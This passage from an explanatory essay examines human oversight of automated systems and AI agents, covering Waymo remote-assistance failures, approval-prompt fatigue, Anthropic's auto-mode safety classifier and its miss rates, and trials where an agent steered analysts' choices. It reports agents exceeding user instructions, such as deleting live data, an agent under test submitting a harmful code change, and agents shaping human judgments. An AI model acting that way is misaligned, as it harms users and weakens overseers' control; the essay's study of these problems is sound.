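The car could also treat the answer as evidence instead of as settled fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car puts the chance of active signals at 90% and that assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. In 1,000 such scenes, the signals are active in 900, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in 9 of those. The signals are off in the other 100, and assistants rightly answer "No" in 99. So 9 of the 108 "No" answers are wrong, or one in twelve. A car that obeyed every "No" would pass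 a loading bus after one in twelve of them, whereas staying put usually costs less than a minute. The cost comparison from the previous section would keep the car where it was. (The NTSB has not said how confident the real car was.)

Waymo describes the car as the primary authority, with assistants only advising. Yet the car moved off just after the assistant gave a one-word answer. According to Waymo's letter, the company measures assistants on correctness and handling time, and immediately suspends the certification of any who make a mistake until they retrain. Assistants therefore work under time pressure and are penalized if a decision that is officially the car's goes wrong.

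The Austin error differs from a software defect that Waymo had already reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says cars that had stopped for a school bus would in some circumstances start moving again while its lights or stop arms were still active. Waymo said it had finished installing the fix in mid-November 2025, about two months before the assistant's mistake.

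Violations continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is also looking into a case on 25 March 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate for 2,895 vehicles, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined the causes, so it would be a mistake to blame remote assistance for the violations in general, or to assume that better software would have prevented the one on 12 January.

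### The San Francisco blackout

In San Francisco, three weeks before the Austin case, many questions did not reach a person in time. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks an assistant to confirm that this is safe. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. Requests backed up, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion.

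San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a more severe account. It says over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve the car by hand, and emergency crews moved at least two of those cars. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

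The two accounts are compatible, but they do not show how many of the 1,500 cars stalled because they were waiting for an answer. Soon after the event, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The blackout might have cut off communications, or the cars might have rejected everything the assistants recommended. He also suspected that the industry had poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Waymo's later explanation supports the idea of a backlog but does not rule out the other causes.

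At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said the surge had also slowed its hotline for emergency crews. It had since created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. But its representatives would not say how many cars there were per assistant, how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when the company would have more capacity to respond.

Waymo also made its cars ask for confirmation less often, because people could not keep up with the requests. The company had introduced them out of caution when it had few cars. After the blackout, it began giving the cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This may well be the safer policy, since the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals, but it removes a human check and moves a decision from the assistant on duty to the engineers who write the software.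 On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control, that is acceptable if the engineers understand what the cars will do at a dark signal and accept responsibility for it.

The threshold rule predicts this response. The cost of asking includes the car's waiting time as well as the assistant's time. If an error costs ten times as much as a review on a normal day, a long queue that makes each review five times as expensive lowers the threshold from 90% to 50%. A company that follows the rule will leave more decisions to the machine when its staff are busiest, which may be when conditions are most unusual. Some companies already do this deliberately. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* mentions that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight.

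### Why requests arrive together

A simple queue shows how suddenly such a system can fail. This example uses Waymo's figures for February 2026, 3,000 cars and 70 assistants. The other numbers are invented, because Waymo treats its request rate as a trade secret. Suppose each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. One assistant can then answer 120 requests an hour, and all 70 can answer 8,400.

| Requests per car per hour | Total requests per hour | Assistants needed | Left unanswered after one hour | Wait for a new request by then |
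|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 | 0 | almost none |
| 2 | 6,000 | 50 | 0 | almost none |
| 3 | 9,000 | 75 | 600 | about 4 minutes |
| 5 | 15,000 | 125 | 6,600 | about 47 minutes |

At one request per car per hour, 25 of the 70 assistants are busy, and the system can handle almost three times as many requests with little delay. Above 2.8 requests per car per hour, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. At five, it grows by 6,600 requests every hour. If the rate fell back to one after one hour, the assistants would need another hour and a quarter to clear the backlog, assuming no car resolved its own question in the meantime.

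If cars asked for help for unrelated reasons, such as roadworks or a fallen branch, the 70 assistants would almost never all be busy at once. The number busy would average about 25 and usually stay within about 5 of that, so 70 would be nine standard deviations above the average. But in a blackout, hundreds of cars ask the same question at the same time. The 70 assistants can answer 140 questions a minute, so if 1,000 cars reach dark traffic lights within the same minute and all ask for help, the last car waits about seven minutes.

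A forecast based on hourly averages would barely show that surge, since 1,000 requests add only a third of a request per car over the hour. Waymo plans its staffing using the frequency of requests by city and time of day, and projected trips and mileage. Such data should capture rush hours, but data from ordinary days are of little use for predicting a rare event that affects a whole city.

A shared cause can also weaken the backup arrangements. If one of Waymo's four operations centres fails, software reassigns its work to the others, but a surge in requests reaches all four. Retrieval crews have to drive through the same jammed streets as everyone else. Smith noticed that some of the stalled Waymo cars were blocking other Waymo cars, which might then have needed help too. Since assistants may answer only the types of request they are certified to handle, a surge of one type can overload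 some of them while others sit idle.

A company can also reduce demand. Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, says it monitors how busy its assistants are and can put fewer taxis in service, call in more staff or move requests to another centre. This should work well when demand rises gradually, but it helps less in a sudden blackout, when the cars are already on the road and may need help to leave it.

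Software agents can have the same problem. If a company changes its password system overnight, every agent that uses the old password may stop in the morning and ask for the new one. One answer would serve them all, but only if the software detects that the questions are the same. Otherwise, a person has to answer each one separately while unrelated and perhaps more urgent questions wait.

### Several agents and one person

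*When Should AI Agents Ask?*, from October 2026, models mathematically how agents should compete for a person's attention. Each agent has a task that lacks one piece of information. In each period, it can search existing records for the information or continue with work that does not depend on it. It can also send a question to a person all the agents share, who is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. An agent can keep searching after it asks, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first, much as a Waymo car may resolve its own question.

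For an agent that has asked its question and has no other work left, another search is worthwhile while the person is unavailable if

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c.$$

Here $q(k)$ is the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures. It falls with each failure because the information looks less likely to be in the records. The cost of a search is $c$, the cost of the person's time to answer is $\eta$, and the cost of each period of delay is $w$. The chance that she is available in a given period is $a$, so the expected wait is $1/a$ periods. A successful search saves both the person's time and the wait.

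Suppose the information has a 60% chance of being in the records, a search finds it half the time if it is there, and the person is available in half of all periods. With $w$ and $\eta$ both equal to 1 and $c$ equal to 0.1, the agent should give up after five failed searches. If the person were available in only one period in ten, the agent should continue until the seventh, by the same formula. So agents should do more themselves when people are scarce, and Waymo also moved in this direction after the blackout.

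Less obviously, an agent with plenty of other work should often ask its question sooner, because the person can answer while it works. In one example, the person has to answer 50% of the time, and adding one unit of other work raises this to 75%. Letting an agent withdraw its question can also make it better to ask sooner, because it reduces the downside of asking early. A manager who judges agents by how rarely they ask may therefore prefer a worse design.

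The main negative result is that no score computed separately for each task can always identify which question the person should answer first. Suppose task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. But suppose there is also a task C, which is the least urgent and which only she can resolve. She should then answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free for C. Adding C reverses the order of A and B without changing either task.

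The jammed taxis in San Francisco were a physical example of this. Answering the car that has waited longest may not help if another stalled car is blocking it, and the most urgent question may be a trivial one from a car in an ambulance's path. A dispatcher therefore needs to know how the cars affect each other and everyone else on the street, and cannot work that out from each car's uncertainty alone.

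Finding the ideal order becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proposes an approximation based on pairs. It calculates how much extra delay each pair of tasks causes by sharing the person, then chooses the action with the lowest estimated total cost. Suppose two tasks both need the person and have no other work left. If delay costs 4 per period for one and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time, the task with the lower delay cost should wait an extra two periods on average, which adds 2 to the total cost. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for deciding when to ask.

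In the model, the person's answers are always correct, so it could not have predicted the error in Austin. Each agent's chance of finding its own answer is also independent of the others', whereas in a blackout the same fault affects them all. The model also requires an accurate probability of success for each search, but many agents are poor judges of their own chances. The method is probably most useful in an office where one person oversees a few agents with unrelated tasks, and least useful in an emergency.

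### Safe stops

Some questions will get no answer in time however well a company manages its queue, so the system needs a way to stop safely. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, requires its trucks to remain safe whenever an assistant does not respond, for example by pulling off the motorway. Zoox says its cars can pull over without a connection to an assistant, and Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

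A good safe stop removes the deadline. Once a truck is standing in a lay-by, a human assistant can spend ten minutes on a question she would otherwise have had to answer in ten seconds, so the stop improves her judgement as well as protecting people on the road. But she decides only what the truck does next, because the engineers who chose the stop have already decided what it does while it waits for her answer.

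Much depends on where the vehicle stops. Engineers call a safe stopped state a "minimal risk condition", and Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard should set a lower limit on what counts as one. Under that standard, a car with Level 4 automation must be able to reach such a state without a human driver. If a car simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith says, it arguably belongs at Level 3, which relies on a person to take over. By that test, the cars that blocked San Francisco's intersections had not reached a safe stop. They had moved the risk to the people around them, including whoever was waiting for the ambulance.

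Stopping can also be the right response at first but leave work for a person. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and stopped in the traffic lane. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. At the scene of a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to move a Waymo car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he needed about 30 seconds to get in, then almost a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a nearby garage. Spending three minutes on a stopped car is a short interruption on most days, but doing the same for 1,500 cars would take 75 hours of people's time.

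A software agent can also be hard to stop safely. If it freezes halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another, it may leave both databases unusable, so its designers have to choose in advance the points at which it can pause or undo its work. The agent should ask a person before it passes the last such point, since afterwards the person may have only bad options.

A safe stop also works only if the system can detect that it lacks an answer. The car in Austin had already stopped where the law required it to stay. A system that stays stopped when nobody replies would have kept it there, but the assistant replied, so the car drove on.

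## How carefully people review what AI agents ask them

A person's answer adds control only if she has judged the question herself. Saying yes to an approval prompt is the quickest way to get on with the job.

### How repeated requests change the reviewer

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's suggestion against other evidence, and errors of omission, in which they overlook something because the machine gave no warning. The bank's clerk makes an error of commission if she refuses the customer's payment to her builder, without telephoning, because the program scored it as suspicious. She makes an error of omission if she misses another strange payment on the same account because the program did not flag it. People also misjudge how they will behave. In an early experiment with pilots, everyone who received a false automated instruction to shut down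 an engine followed it, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the engine's power.

Anchoring is a related effect, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The first number or proposal that people hear pulls their later judgements towards it, so they tend to adjust a proposal instead of looking for a different one. This applies to approval requests because the agent always makes the first proposal.

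Reviewers tire because nearly every request is harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a proper check takes 20 seconds. A reviewer then has to read carefully for about five and a half hours to catch one dangerous request. Almost every careless approval has no bad consequence, so she learns from experience to see careful reading as wasted effort. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe because routine requests use up the attention needed for dangerous ones. The argument is based on modelling, not a trial with people.

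Even an attentive reviewer may not have enough information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files partly to the user's review. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but its effects depend on the script's contents.

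*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so awareness of the danger is evidently not enough to prevent it. However, the survey cannot show which came first, and heavy users may hear of more incidents. Careless approval matters because some of an agent's actions, such as deleting data, leave no trace in the finished code.

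### Anthropic's figures for Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier reported 93%. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

Users' settings reveal more about how carefully they review requests. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow certain shell commands (text instructions to the computer), and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off altogether. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so these settings are not necessarily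 a considered policy.

To find out whether people notice danger, somebody has to put danger in front of them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Anthropic also ran the same commands past auto mode, the classifier that is now the default on several plans. The published totals give this breakdown:

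| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the human check would have added about half a percentage point. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier stopped, but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6.

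Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

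### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. But it has also published unfavourable results about its classifier and let an outside company, Apollo Research, test it for weaknesses. After changes prompted by this work, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's artificial test cases fell from 12% to 7%.

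The test conditions probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They were not working on their own code, so a deleted file would not have affected them, and people with a live database to lose may read more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers would notice such a command in their own work, though it would take a very large correction to bring it near 89%.

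Because each tester saw only one planted command, the experiment also cannot show whether every tester notices about one dangerous command in seven, or whether one tester in seven reads everything and the rest read nothing. In the second case, a company could find the careful testers and give them the job of reviewing.

The evidence for a decline over a session has a similar weakness because it compares different people. Testers who click through quickly presumably reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group may include more of them. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the timing of the planted command. Fatigue is still the most likely explanation for much of such a large decline.

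The comparison of real sessions is the weakest part. Users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do different work from people who don't. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, and auto mode would have no advantage. If the grading model misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier, auto mode will also look safer than it is.

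An independent comparison, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), found a very different result. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

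Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, the automated review about 54%, and people with standing rules about 40%. The gap between the first two is small for a study of this size, but people clearly did far better than Anthropic's testers. Several conditions made overreach easier for them to catch. More than a third of the actions were improper, compared with one planted command in a whole session for the testers. The prompts also described actions in plain language, the day was short, and participants had practised on examples beforehand.

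The group with standing rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet let more overreach through. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 improper actions that went ahead. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected already. Yan compared whole designs and cannot isolate the cause, but asking less often evidently does not by itself make people more careful.

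### Why people reject plans but approve prompts

Claude Code also shows users a plan before it starts some tasks, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans. The same population rejects only 3% of approval prompts, so its passivity toward those prompts cannot be a fixed trait of people who work with agents.

A plan differs from a prompt in several ways that could explain the gap. It comes before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about what she wants. It is written in ordinary language, and rejecting it leads to a better plan, whereas rejecting a command mid-task mostly leads to delay. Most importantly, only the user knows what she is trying to achieve, while she may have no opinion about a particular shell command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found the same division of labour in about 400,000 sessions, where people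 typically made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

This suggests that the form of a request affects how well people answer it, and that asking about purpose makes better use of human judgement than asking about a command. But the evidence is indirect. Plans may be wrong more often than commands are dangerous, so equally attentive users would reject plans more often. Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds. Anthropic's study did not test whether people would find a dangerous step planted in a plan, and such a step could be hard to spot in a long one.

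### When the agent argues for an answer

When an agent asks a broad question, it may have shaped the answer before the person considers it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this with 50 professional analysts. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

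The work required four choices of method on which competent analysts could disagree. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, but the analysts did not know this. The agent was told to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly went against it.

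Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, report that the analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A simple calculation shows how strong that is. Suppose the agent settles a share $d$ of the decisions, and on the rest the analysts choose without regard to it and agree by luck half the time. Then

$$d + \frac{1-d}{2} = 0.86, \quad\text{so}\quad d = 0.72.$$

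The result is the same as if the coin had settled 72% of the decisions and the analysts 28%. The agent's assigned preference had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, which was not statistically significant. But the choices of method had already done much to determine that recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, against 61% for always guessing the more common one.

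Many of the analysts probably had no view for the agent to change. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts did have a view and the agent disagreed, the analysts changed their position 60% of the time.

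Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. A manager who read those explanations would have seen an expert giving sound reasons for a defensible choice, with no sign that a coin flip had decided it.

Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake here, because both options were reasonable and an analyst with no preference between them loses little by taking a suggestion. The agent was also instructed to take sides, the data were synthetic, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Still, KIberblick reports that in a check with no assigned side, the agent picked the same five options in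 91% of runs. If analysts in different organisations use the same agent, they may reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

When an AI system escalates a problem, a person can understand every argument and sign the result, yet still have decided rather little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more generally that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

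### Evidence from other kinds of decision

Studies found problems with human-machine teams before agents were common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It found that, on average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Combining the two tended to help when people were more accurate than the machine and to hurt when they were less accurate. Teams therefore often failed to let the more accurate of the two decide. The systems in those experiments mostly gave a single prediction or suggestion, so the averages do not apply directly to agents that work for an hour before asking something.

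In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. Chatbots raised the share of best choices by over 20 percentage points when they promoted the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 points when they promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less than the chatbots did.

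With those effects, advice improves decisions on average only if it is right more than about 60% of the time, since $20p > 30(1-p)$ when $p > 0.6$. A good system easily meets that standard on ordinary cases, but one that escalates below a confidence threshold sends people the cases on which it is least reliable. If the bank's program escalates a payment because it is only 55% sure of fraud, but still labels it "probable fraud", the clerk might do better without the label.

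People do not always defer to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight, so on average the predictions did not improve their work. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent, although both came from the same X-ray and their agreement was therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate tests. One difference from the approval prompt may be that a radiologist can form an opinion from the image, while a developer who sees an unfamiliar command has little basis for questioning the agent's choice.

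In some settings, AI help makes reviewers better. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Analysts who used it gave verdicts that were 77% more accurate than a control group's, and they found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute. Bono works for Microsoft, but the explanation is plausible. Part of the gain came from the order in which the agent presented the emails, which directed analysts' attention to the cases where it was useful. A stream of nearly identical approval prompts draws attention away from such cases.

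Human review has also stopped a serious attempt at harm outside the laboratory. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how, in July 2026, an AI agent under test submitted a harmful code change to a public software project and a human reviewer refused it. The institute warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### Software that screens before a person does

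Anthropic responded to its figures by asking people to approve fewer actions. In auto mode, ordinary code first allows actions that only read or search, and edits to files within the project, which users can review and reverse. A classifier checks everything else, first with a fast filter that leans towards blocking, then with a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and normally looks for a safer way to continue, though it may ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over the approvals. If no person is present, the program ends the session, a form of safe stop.

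The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. The analysts in the farming trial had no such protection.

Requests that do reach a person now carry more information. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If such mistakes were independent, three in a row would happen by chance about 6 times in 100 million. They are not fully independent, because an agent may retry something harmless in a similar way. Still, a person who gets a request after three blocks has good reason to think something unusual is happening. She can look at everything the agent has been trying to do, which is closer to judging a plan than a command.

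The drawback is that the user never sees the actions the classifier wrongly allows. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The fast filter alone would have missed only 6.6%, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. By accepting more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, Anthropic set an escalation threshold for all its users.

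The classifier outperforms the review that people actually do, but Anthropic calls the change "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully examines each action. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

In auto mode, users supervise most actions instead of approving each one, although experienced users interrupt more often than newcomers. If human control requires a person to decide on each action, auto mode gives it up. But under the old arrangement, most people approved commands without really deciding, and they were still left with the blame when a command turned out badly.

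Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions of tracking and tracing give a more useful answer. A classifier that stops a deletion the user did not want tracks her reasons better than she does herself if she approves the deletion without reading the request. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger and wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The user knows better than any software what she has consented to, so there is a strong case for asking her when an action is dangerous and her instructions are vague.

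Tracing requires someone who understands the system and takes responsibility for it. Anthropic's engineers wrote the default rules and know the miss rates. Company administrators can add rules, including absolute bans. An administrator who has read the rules, weighed them against what her company could lose and deliberately chosen the mode would satisfy this condition better than a tired developer answering her fiftieth prompt. A user who finds the mode already switched on has made no such decision. If she and Anthropic each leave the other to deal with the risk, there is a responsibility gap.

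In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans, while noting that its published data apply only to Claude Code. Yan's participants, who supervised email, purchases and personal data, are more like the people who will use those apps. In that experiment, a person who answered every prompt blocked at least as much overreach as the automated review did.

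## Whether people keep the skills to take over

The people in Yan's experiment could judge an agent's actions because they knew what they had asked for. Many escalated cases also require expertise. When the bank's clerk calls a customer about a suspicious payment, she has to recognise a swindler's story when the customer repeats it. She learned to do that partly by handling the ordinary payments that the program now handles.

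### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can make the human operator's job both harder and more important. In her account, designers tend to see operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not think how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support for any of them.

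One of those tasks is to take over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator who has to move a process to a new level makes few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. An inexperienced one overshoots and overcorrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent his time watching a computer may have become an inexperienced one. When the output swings, he may not know whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged an adjustment. Takeovers also tend to come when the process is behaving strangely, so he needs more skill than usual.

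Knowledge also fades when people seldom use it. Bainbridge argued that operators develop a working knowledge of a plant only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching cannot replace experience. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

The operator's other task is to monitor the computer, but experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep paying attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the computer instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the company installed the computer because it makes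 better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for checking those decisions.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the most spending on training. Operators in a plant with frequent alarms practise as part of their normal work, but where alarms are rare, the company has to provide practice separately, for instance on a simulator. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so operators also have to learn general strategies for solving problems. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply intelligence.

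Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's research, and some steps have better support than others. Its claims about the limits of vigilance came from experiments, but its worry about later generations of operators was speculative. Escalation also removes one of the difficulties the paper describes, since people do not have to watch for problems that the machine reports. Bainbridge thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, so her argument is strongest for sudden handovers and weaker for a payment that can wait an hour.

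### From 2,000 cases a year to 20

Suppose a specialist used to handle 2,000 cases a year, and a system now handles all but 1% of them. She now receives 20 cases a year, about one every two and a half weeks, and all of them are hard.

That comparison overstates the change in one respect. If the system escalates the hardest 1%, those 20 cases were already among her 2,000. She gets as much practice with hard cases as before and loses only the 1,980 easier ones. Bainbridge's argument therefore depends on whether routine work maintains the skill that hard cases require. It probably does to some extent, because people learn from routine cases what normal looks like and stay fluent in the basic steps. A clerk who sees only suspicious payments may forget how odd many honest ones look. The size of this effect presumably varies by job.

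Staffing matters as much as the percentage of cases escalated. A company with 100 such specialists has 200,000 cases a year and now escalates 2,000. If it keeps all 100 specialists, each sees 20 a year. If it keeps only one, she is as busy as before and may become very good at hard cases, although Mitchell and colleagues argue that constant oversight also wears down the overseer. But the company then has only one job in which a newcomer could learn the work, down from 100. And if the system fails for a day, she receives about 800 cases and can handle eight.

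People can be unable to take over for several reasons. Deskilling, in the strict sense, is the loss of a skill that someone has stopped using. A person who still has the skill may lack situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening now and what is likely to happen next. A newcomer may never acquire the skill at all. Evidence of one of these problems is not evidence of the others, and they have different remedies. For example, ten extra minutes with the case file can restore a clerk's situation awareness but cannot teach her to recognise fraud.

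### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspected growths on her screen. The usual measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancerous. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

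Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

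If AI caused the whole fall, doctors working without it missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 examinations than before. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

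The results from AI-assisted examinations give some support to the first objection. In those examinations, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Busier clinics or a different mix of patients could have lowered both the assisted and unassisted rates. The data also fit the explanation Budzyń and colleagues suggest, that AI appeared to help only because unassisted performance had declined. They add that the same decline may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in earlier randomised trials.

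The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men it went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not a significant change. By a rough calculation, those five doctors account for about two thirds of the missing detections. The centres that started with the highest rates had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter most for cancer, was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063).

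Budzyń and colleagues replied to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), by describing their study as hypothesis-generating and calling for better trials.

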